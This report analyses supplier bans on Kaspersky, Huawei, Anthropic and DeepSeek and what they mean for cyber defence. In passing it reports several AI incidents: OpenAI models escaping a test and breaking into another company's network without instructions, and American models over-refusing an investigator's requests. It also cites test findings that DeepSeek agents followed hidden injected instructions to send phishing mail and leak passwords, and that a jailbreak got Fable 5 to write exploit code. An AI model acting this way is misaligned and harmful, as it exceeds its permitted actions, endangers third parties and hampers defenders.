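Removing the model may not be enough, because the code and documents it helped write remain. The trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on what to do when the products they sold contained such material. If a program that Claude helped write counts as an Anthropic product, a contractor might have to review years of its own code, often with no record of which lines the model wrote.

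## What bans do to cyber defence

Governments ban suppliers mainly to make computers safer, so even an expensive ban may be worthwhile if it works. A ban closes one route an enemy could use to enter a system, but it can also take away a product that was keeping other enemies out, or cut off a company whose researchers warn everyone about new attacks.

To work out whether a ban helped overall, an analyst would have to estimate how many break-ins it prevented and how many it allowed. The number prevented depends on how likely the enemy was to break in through the banned product, and whether it found another way in after the ban. The number allowed depends on how well the replacement detects attacks, how long users went without protection, and what the banned company would have discovered and shared. The best evidence would come from comparing organisations that switched with similar ones that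 didn't. This is difficult because governments order everyone to switch at once, and because many victims hide break-ins or never notice them. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for Kaspersky, Huawei or Anthropic.

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky's researchers were unusually good at finding spyware that others had missed. In 2012 they announced that they had found Flame, a spying program that had been on computers in the Middle East for at least two years. In 2015 they exposed a group whose tools could hide in a hard drive's built-in software and survive if the owner wiped the disk. In 2023 they found that attackers had been taking over iPhones, including those of Kaspersky's own staff, with messages that the owner did not have to open. Apple then fixed the flaws the attackers had used, for all its customers.

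Some of these discoveries were unwelcome to the US government. Press reports attributed Flame to the United States and Israel, and outside experts widely linked the hard-drive tools to the National Security Agency (NSA). Exposing an American operation harms US intelligence even if it makes ordinary computers safer. But Kaspersky also helped the NSA at least once. Politico reported in 2019 that the company had passed on some odd Twitter messages in 2016, which helped investigators catch a contractor who had taken home a huge quantity of secret files.

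The 2024 ban on Kaspersky did not cover threat intelligence, training or advice that was purely informational, according to the National Law Review. IBM argued that American businesses could still benefit from Kaspersky's work on hacker groups. That is probably true of anything Kaspersky publishes. But antivirus makers learn about new attacks partly from their customers' computers, so with few American customers, Kaspersky will see fewer attacks on Americans. There seems to be no public measure of whether it now shares less with US defenders.

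Ordinary users lost their Kaspersky software. Kaspersky began closing its US operations on 20 July 2024 (International Trade Insights, 2024) and arranged to transfer about a million American customers to UltraAV, a little-known antivirus program from an American company. In September many Windows users found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the transfer, but many had not understood that it would happen automatically.

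The automatic switch kept people from going without protection. It also showed that Kaspersky could replace the security software on users' computers overnight, which was the kind of deep access that had worried the government. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, made this point at the time.

Customers who switched from Kaspersky promptly probably lost little protection, because Windows includes a free antivirus program, Microsoft Defender, and several paid products do about as well as Kaspersky's in laboratory tests. Those who kept Kaspersky's software were worse off. Bitsight's *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* counted nearly 22,000 organisations worldwide whose computers were contacting Kaspersky's update servers in April 2024. By late November, use in the United States had fallen by 58 percent, but 19 government bodies there still seemed to have the software, according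 to TechRadar's *Government employees are still using Kaspersky despite the ban*. Because updates had been cut off, the remaining users may have kept a suspected route for intruders while losing protection against new malware.

Bitsight's figures measure use, not infections. No public study seems to show whether infections rose or fell after the ban.

### Huawei and Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 it emerged that hackers working for the Chinese state, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American phone companies including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine victims. The hackers took records of who had called whom, listened to some calls by people involved in the presidential campaigns, and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

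This was much of the harm that Congress had feared from Huawei, but the hackers did not need Huawei's help. In August 2025 American and allied security agencies reported that the group had mostly exploited publicly known flaws, for which fixes already existed. The agencies named products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks.

The intrusions show that keeping Huawei out of a phone network does not keep Chinese intelligence out, because China had several other routes into these carriers. The ban may still have been useful. The big carriers had little or no Huawei equipment, so nobody can tell how much worse the spying would have been if they had used more of it. The spying might also have been harder to end. A carrier can ask Cisco to help clear hackers out of a Cisco router, but it could not safely ask Huawei for the same help if it suspected Huawei of letting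 them in.

A better criticism is that the government paid far more attention to who made the equipment than to how well carriers looked after it. The FCC's programme for replacing Huawei equipment does nothing about an unpatched Cisco router in a large carrier's network. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions. It withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that carriers had already agreed to improve their security.

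### Mythos inside the US government

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. The next month, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 40 organisations so that they could find and fix their own flaws first.

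The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used the model anyway, according to two sources cited in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One of them said that other parts of the department were using it too. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that NSA staff tried it on Microsoft's software and were impressed by its speed. By June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, according to Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. The journal called the arrangement "legally murky".

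Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, published in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified some weaknesses within hours in a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that fast. Even the milder account suggests that the model was useful, since these networks are among the best protected in the country.

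The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, banks and power plants, did not have Mythos in April. The evidence that the ban was the cause is weak, because Judge Lin had already blocked the government-wide ban in March and Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the agency had lost more than a third of its staff, but could not establish whether these losses had slowed it down. The White House was meanwhile trying to get the model for civilian agencies. One official told Axios, "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid. So you want Anthropic" (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)).

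CISA got Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, still without clear White House guidance on how to use it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By early July, CISA was using it to scan federal agencies' code and had found a large number of flaws, according to Paganini's *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (2026), which cites Reuters. Many of those flaws were presumably there in April and went unfound for longer because of the delay, whoever was responsible for it.

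### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way past some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also raised concerns, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

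An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Its other models stayed available.

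Commerce stretched export law to issue the order, relying on its powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

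The government argued that Anthropic had released a dangerous model and then ignored a warning. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. He denied that the dispute with the Pentagon played any part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who gave another reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks. If officials believed either account, they had some reason to act within hours and settle the details later, because a hostile government could do a lot with such a model in a week.

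The published evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models could also identify them. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Katie Moussouris, a security researcher to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kinds of question defenders normally ask. The government has not published a competing technical assessment. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them by the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

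More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. The order shortened that preparation time further. But the two models had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on them yet. Most defenders lost an improvement they were about to get, but could keep working as they had the week before.

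Some NSA analysts learned that they would no longer have Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. So did the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The red teams lost access because their permission to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. One source thought the agency might still have earlier versions under other arrangements. The order did not bar US citizens, whom the NSA employs. The agency's teams lost the model only because Anthropic had to switch it off for everyone.

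The NSA's loss in June came from the export order, not the Pentagon's designation, so it isn't part of the harm done by the designation. The NSA had used Mythos for about two months while the designation was in force. A Nextgov headline nevertheless placed the loss "amid Anthropic supply chain dispute", and Hegseth encouraged the connection by saying that the export order proved him right to drop the company. The Pentagon made its designation because it doubted that it could rely on Anthropic, while Commerce issued the export order because it feared that Anthropic's product would be too useful to the wrong people.

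On 26 June, two weeks into the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026)). His letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to government-approved American organisations.

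Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She said the new blocks leave the organisations that most need AI's help more exposed, since most of them will never qualify for Mythos. If she is right, the order's most lasting effect on defenders is a somewhat less helpful model.

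### How far other models fill the gap

If rival models can find the same flaws, withdrawing one model does little harm to defenders. Anthropic's own tests suggest they sometimes can. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, both found the flaws described in Amazon's report. The executives who wrote to the government described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

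That argument is awkward for the order's critics, because if Mythos is nothing special, losing it did defenders little harm. The government had the opposite problem, because the more dangerous it thought Mythos was, the more useful the tool it was taking from the NSA. An official told Axios that no other model had matched Mythos.

Both sides may be partly right, because flaws differ in difficulty. Amazon's researchers had found fairly simple ones, and a test on simple flaws cannot separate a good model from a better one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A fair comparison would give each model the same large body of code with known flaws hidden in it, including very hard ones, and record how many flaws, and which ones, each model finds in the same time and at the same cost. Two models with equal scores may find different flaws,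 in which case losing either would mean missing flaws that the other could not find.

A substitute also has to accept defenders' requests, which can matter more than how capable it is. In July 2026 some OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. The victim tried to investigate with American models, but they refused too many of its requests, and it had to use a Chinese one. Five senators described the incident in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). Investigating an attack involves reading malicious code and retracing what the attacker did, which a classifier can easily mistake for planning an attack.

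Attackers have more freedom than defenders to choose which models to use, because they can use stolen accounts or open-weight models they have already downloaded. An order that withdraws an American model from everyone may therefore slow defenders more than attackers. It could still slow attackers who relied on that model, as the White House suspected a Chinese group did.

### Three weeks without a tool

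A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows what determines the size of the loss. A company's software has 600 serious flaws that nobody has found. With an AI tool, its security team finds and fixes 20 a week, so the job takes 30 weeks. Attackers, using their own tool, have a 1 percent chance each week of finding any given remaining flaw. Over the 30 weeks they would find about 90.

If the team loses its tool for the first three weeks and uses a substitute that finds only 8 flaws a week, it falls 12 flaws further behind each week and is 36 behind when the tool returns. If it then goes back to fixing 20 a week, it stays 36 behind for the next 27 weeks, and attackers find about 10 extra flaws in that time (36 × 27 × 1 percent). The first three weeks and a slightly later finish add about one more, for a total of 11.

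| What the team does | Extra flaws that attackers find |
|---|---|
| Has no substitute and never catches up | 18 |
| Uses a substitute that finds 8 a week and never catches up | 11 |
| Uses a substitute that finds 18 a week and never catches up | 2 |
| Uses a substitute that finds 8 a week, then catches up within three weeks | 1 |

Most of the harm comes after the tool is back, because of the backlog that built up without it. A team can avoid nearly all the damage by working overtime to clear the backlog or by using a good substitute during the ban. A team that was already short of programmers might lose nothing, because if it could fix only 8 flaws a week, a tool that found 20 was adding to a list that nobody had time to work through.

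The order could also do some good. Suppose some attackers had been using the same tool, and its withdrawal cuts their weekly chance of finding any given flaw from 1 percent to 0.9 percent for three weeks. With nearly 600 flaws still unfixed, that prevents about two discoveries. The order would then be a net harm to a team that fell behind and stayed there, but a slight net benefit to one that caught up quickly.

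### Relying on one supplier

Defenders who rely on a single model are arguably partly to blame for such a loss. A government order can cut off their access, but so can a technical failure, a price rise or a change of mind by the developer, and none of these requires a hostile supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a respected American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The NSA's red teams were similarly exposed because their use of Mythos depended on one company's programme.

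On this view, a ban can help users by making them find alternatives. The Pentagon had relied on Claude alone for classified work, and without a ban it might have kept putting off looking for others.

But the danger of relying on one supplier is a reason to add a second rather than ban the first. An agency that can choose from four developers is harder to disrupt than one with three, and it can check its code with models that may find different flaws. A government could require a tested backup tool for every important security task. This costs money, because staff have to keep trying the backup on real work, but in the example above a good backup cut the attackers' extra discoveries from 18 to 2.

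A backup tool also has to be safe from whatever makes the main one unavailable. On 26 June, while the public still had no access to Fable 5, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Security teams outside that group could use neither model, even if they had planned to use one as a backup for the other.

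## Bans on models that anyone can download

A security team that wants a backup nobody can switch off can run an open-weight model on its own computers, since the developer cannot withdraw the copy even if a government orders it to. This makes a ban on such a model harder to define than a ban on Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. A government that bans DeepSeek could mean any of four things:

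- DeepSeek's app and website
- its servers, which other companies' software can use through its API
- its weights, running on someone else's computers
- products that other people have built from those weights, for example by training them further

The worry about data going to China applies to the app and the servers, but censorship, weaknesses and hidden behaviour from training can appear in all four. Further training can change these traits without removing them.

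Microsoft treated DeepSeek's app differently from its R1 model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that staff could not use the app, partly because of where the data went. At the time, Microsoft was selling access to R1 on its own cloud.

### What the DeepSeek bans cover

| Government | Date | Who has to comply | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Handling the data of people in Italy, so the app and servers |
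| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Government bodies, public schools, state companies, critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's AI service |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | State employees | The app on state devices |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal government bodies | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries; app stores for two months | Access from government computers; new downloads by the public |
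| United States | 24 July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | All four |

In February 2025, New York and Virginia followed Texas in restricting official use of DeepSeek. The US Navy and NASA had already told their staff not to use it. None of these governments seems to have announced an end to its restrictions.

The early bans were mainly about data. At the time, there was little public evidence about the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, examined R1 within a week of its release. But a former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

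South Korea's case suggests that a company can fix the data problem well enough to satisfy a regulator. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the South Korean government restricted DeepSeek on government computers over data collection and possible leaks. The privacy regulator separately had new downloads suspended, and found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores in late April 2025.

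The American order of July 2026 goes furthest. DHS used FASCSA to order many agencies at once to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove what they already had. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It exempts national security systems, though a December 2025 law had already dealt with DeepSeek on those of the intelligence agencies. Businesses and private citizens can still use DeepSeek.

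An agency with a compelling reason, such as a critical task that depended on the product, could ask for an exception within 60 days. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order, so a supplier that first heard of the order in October would have been too late to ask its customers to request one.

Most of DHS's stated reasons concern the app and the servers. It warned that Chinese authorities could access data on DeepSeek's servers, that the company may track its users, and that outside researchers had found critical flaws in the iPhone app. It also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Conventional malware is the lesser worry, because model weights are numbers and a host can inspect the short program that comes with them. DHS's stated reasons are therefore weakest for the broadest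 part of the order, the ban on other companies' products. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security.

The order names only one company, so it does not stop an agency from installing open-weight models from other Chinese developers, such as Kimi, GLM or Qwen. No federal order of 2026 seems to bar civilian agencies from using Chinese models as a class. Awesome Capital's blog post *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reported in June that the government had also held off adding DeepSeek to its trade blacklist. That list restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so adding DeepSeek would not have stopped anyone from downloading the weights.

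### What tests of the models found

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The most important finding for an agency concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. An agency that ran DeepSeek on its own servers would keep its data from DeepSeek, but a hijacked agent might still give the data to a criminal.

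CAISI also found that the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This is a serious problem for a public chatbot, but less so for a tool that only an agency's own staff can use. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

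Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Later CAISI tests suggest that being easy to hijack is a weakness of particular models, not of everything made in China. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of this newer Chinese model and ran them on its own servers. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked. Against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

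Censorship can depend on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. An agency that tested a translation tool only in English could miss most of the bias its Chinese-speaking users would see.

A model can endanger people who do not use it. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Barring civil servants from using Kimi K3 would not reduce this danger, because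 attackers could still download it.

### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) contains the most detailed public evidence of odd behaviour in DeepSeek's weights. The security company downloaded R1 and gave it 50 programming tasks. It then repeated each task with 121 combinations of irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts for every model it tested.

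When CrowdStrike gave R1 no added details, 19 percent of its programs had security flaws. Lawfare reports a similar rate, 16 percent, for a Western open-source model in the same test. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2 percent. The rise was about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike described as an increase of almost 50 percent, relative to the starting rate.

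There were 250 answers for each combination, so the Tibet figure means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Chance would make a few of the 121 combinations look bad, but it would be no more likely to affect politically sensitive subjects than others. The details that made the code worse included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

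A second AI model did most of the grading. A human checked 85 of the answers, and on those the model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. Grading errors would matter most if they were more common for some subjects than for others.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. The risk is small for a US agency that handles farm payments, since its prompts would rarely mention Tibet. But the result shows that a model can pass an ordinary coding test and still perform worse when a prompt mentions a subject the test left out.

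### Whether the bans reduced use

The July order may have had almost no direct effect on federal agencies. It covers 102 agencies, but no public disclosures indicate that any of them was running DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The order may matter more for software that agencies buy from others, about which even less is known.

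Use outside government grew quickly while the early bans spread. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. Most of the bans did not apply to private users, and the count started in the month DeepSeek released R1, so the increase does not mean the bans failed. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve a million people, and an automated system may download the same file every night.

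OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, measured use more directly. In a 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it found that Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent of its weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Its customers are mostly developers who like to try new models, so the share among ordinary businesses was probably lower.

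American companies have also built products on Chinese weights. In February 2025, as the first bans were spreading, the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. In October, Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Nobody seems to have counted such products before and after the bans. A ban on official use gives a company little reason to switch models unless it sells to the government.

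Users of DeepSeek's models have a financial reason to keep using them despite a ban. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

Good American alternatives may do more than bans to draw users away from Chinese models. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1, though it is also much smaller and easier to run. Google offers open-weight models too, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first in July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

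### Finding DeepSeek inside another product

*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) described other companies' products as a major challenge in tracking DeepSeek. Suppose an agency buys a program that summarises letters from the public. The supplier took DeepSeek's weights, trained them further on old letters and runs the result in Virginia. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic until they have removed DeepSeek, but this program's traffic would look normal because nothing goes to China.

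The agency can start by asking the supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA) issued new contract terms for AI in October 2026. Officials can use them at once, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must make their best efforts to vet subcontractors, document those efforts and collect attestations, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. They must also report a material violation within 72 hours.

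The clause does not require a contractor to pass on to its subcontractors the terms about the foreign origin or control of certain open models, even though a subcontractor may have chosen the model. It also does not apply when a contractor uses AI only on its internal systems, so it would not reveal that DeepSeek had written the program's code.

A supplier may also know a model's origin and not disclose it. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, released a model without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, and confirmed this only after a user spotted the name.

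If the supplier lets an inspector see the weights, the inspector can compute a short code from the file, called a hash, and compare it with the hash of DeepSeek's published file. A match proves that the files are identical. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so this test misses any model that the supplier has trained further.

Comparing the models' weights works better. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, while two models trained separately from scratch have weights that barely resemble each other, so the letter program's weights would still resemble those of DeepSeek's model. A supplier could hide this by shuffling the weights in ways that leave the answers unchanged, and the inspector would then need a comparison that ignores their order.

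Many suppliers will not hand over their weights, but the inspector can still send the same few thousand prompts to the product and to DeepSeek's model, and look for shared refusals and unusual mistakes. This evidence is weaker because a supplier can train the refusals away, as Perplexity did. Similar answers also don't show who copied whom. An American model might resemble DeepSeek's because DeepSeek learned from it. US security agencies said in September 2026 that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted huge amounts of text from American models, though China has dismissed such claims.

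The hardest case is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 by training Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, on R1's output. An inspector who compared weights would find an American model, but CrowdStrike found the same political bias in the code the model wrote, often more extreme. If an American supplier trained a model on R1's output, only its training records would show the connection to DeepSeek.

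It is unclear whether the DHS order covers that supplier. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could include a model trained on DeepSeek's answers or, read literally, any program that DeepSeek helped to write. Contractors had the same uncertainty about code written with Claude.

An agency could instead test how each product behaves, whichever model it was built on. It could try known hijacking attacks, ask sensitive questions in every language its users speak, and request code for customers in both Tibet and Texas. These tests would also catch flaws in American models. They need not take long, since the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. But they could still miss behaviour triggered by a secret cue, in which case the agency's only warning would be knowing whose weights the product contained.

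## What a ban teaches other developers

DeepSeek could have done little to avoid the American order, because it cannot stop being subject to Chinese law. Anthropic did have a choice, and it kept its two usage restrictions even though Hegseth had told the company what he would do in response. Other American developers were negotiating with the Pentagon then or soon afterwards, and they could see the consequences of refusing.

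Other developers might have learned to accept whatever the government asks, to avoid government work, or to refuse as Anthropic did. Which lesson they took depends largely on whether a company that refuses loses only the contract or much more.

### The price of refusing

Suppose a government asks a developer to drop a usage restriction. In money terms, the developer does better by refusing if

*R* + *G* > *C* + *qP*

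- *R* is what the restriction is worth to the developer, meaning the most it would give up to keep it.
- *G* is the gain from customers and staff who prefer a company that refuses.
- *C* is the value of the contract.
- *P* is any further loss the government inflicts as a penalty, and *q* is the chance that it does so.

If the government simply buys from someone else, *P* is zero and the developer loses only the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years.

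Anthropic's executives estimated a much higher penalty in statements to the court in March, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk, and that the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions".

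Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, listed deals that the dispute had already hurt. Anthropic lost more than $100 million in expected revenue when a partner switched models for its Food and Drug Administration contract. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million were disrupted. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one. Together these come to about $300 million, one and a half times the value of the Pentagon agreement, and most of it was unrelated to the military.

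The executives had a reason to estimate high, since they were asking a judge for urgent help, and their estimates were of revenue, not profit. But the figures are good enough for a rough example. Suppose a developer values its restriction at $300 million and expects refusal to bring in another $100 million, and the contract is worth the full $200 million.

| Penalty if the government imposes it | Chance that it does | Expected penalty | Net gain from refusing |
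|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | +$200 million |
| $500 million | 20% | $100 million | +$100 million |
| $500 million | 50% | $250 million | −$50 million |
| $3 billion | 5% | $150 million | +$50 million |
| $3 billion | 50% | $1.5 billion | −$1.3 billion |

If refusing carried no penalty, the Pentagon would have to double its $200 million contract before this developer stopped wanting to refuse. If refusing carried an even chance of losing $3 billion, the developer would accept the government's terms even if it earned nothing from them. A 7 percent chance of that loss amounts to an expected loss of $210 million, which is more than the contract is worth.

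The size of the penalty also depends on how broadly other companies interpret the government's order. Rao's estimate allowed for "how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading". An official who announces a sweeping ban can therefore do much of the damage without enforcing it, because cautious customers will leave without waiting for legal advice on whether they must.

### A rival that accepts

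A developer that refuses also has to think about who gets the business instead. Suppose there are two developers like the one above, each with a $200 million contract. Assume that if both refuse, the Pentagon can't punish either, because it needs at least one of them. Each then keeps the $400 million that refusing is worth to it.

If only one refuses, it faces an even chance of a $500 million penalty, which leaves it with $150 million. Its rival takes both contracts and, say, another $100 million from nervous customers, for a total of $500 million.

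| What the developer gets | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | $400 million | $150 million |
| It accepts | $500 million | $200 million |

Each developer earns more by accepting, whatever its rival does. So both accept and get $200 million each, half of what each would have had if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The developers could escape it by promising each other to refuse, but neither could be sure the other would keep the promise, and American competition law makes such agreements risky. Escaping is harder with more rivals, because the Pentagon needs only one of them to accept.

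A rival's acceptance also limits what a developer's restriction can achieve. The developer can still keep its own models out of mass surveillance, but if it wants to prevent the surveillance, refusing does little good once a rival has supplied a model.

A developer could still have reason to refuse under this model. A company that refuses alone may attract more customers and staff than one of several that refuse together. If refusing alone brought in an extra $100 million, refusing would be worth $250 million when the rival accepts, which is more than accepting would be worth. A developer may also value its restriction far above $300 million. Anthropic wrote in February that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Anthropic). If it meant that literally, no penalty would have made it accept.

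### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on the day of the ban. That fits the model, but OpenAI did not simply give up the limits that Anthropic had defended. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that bar its models from carrying out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens for "social credit".

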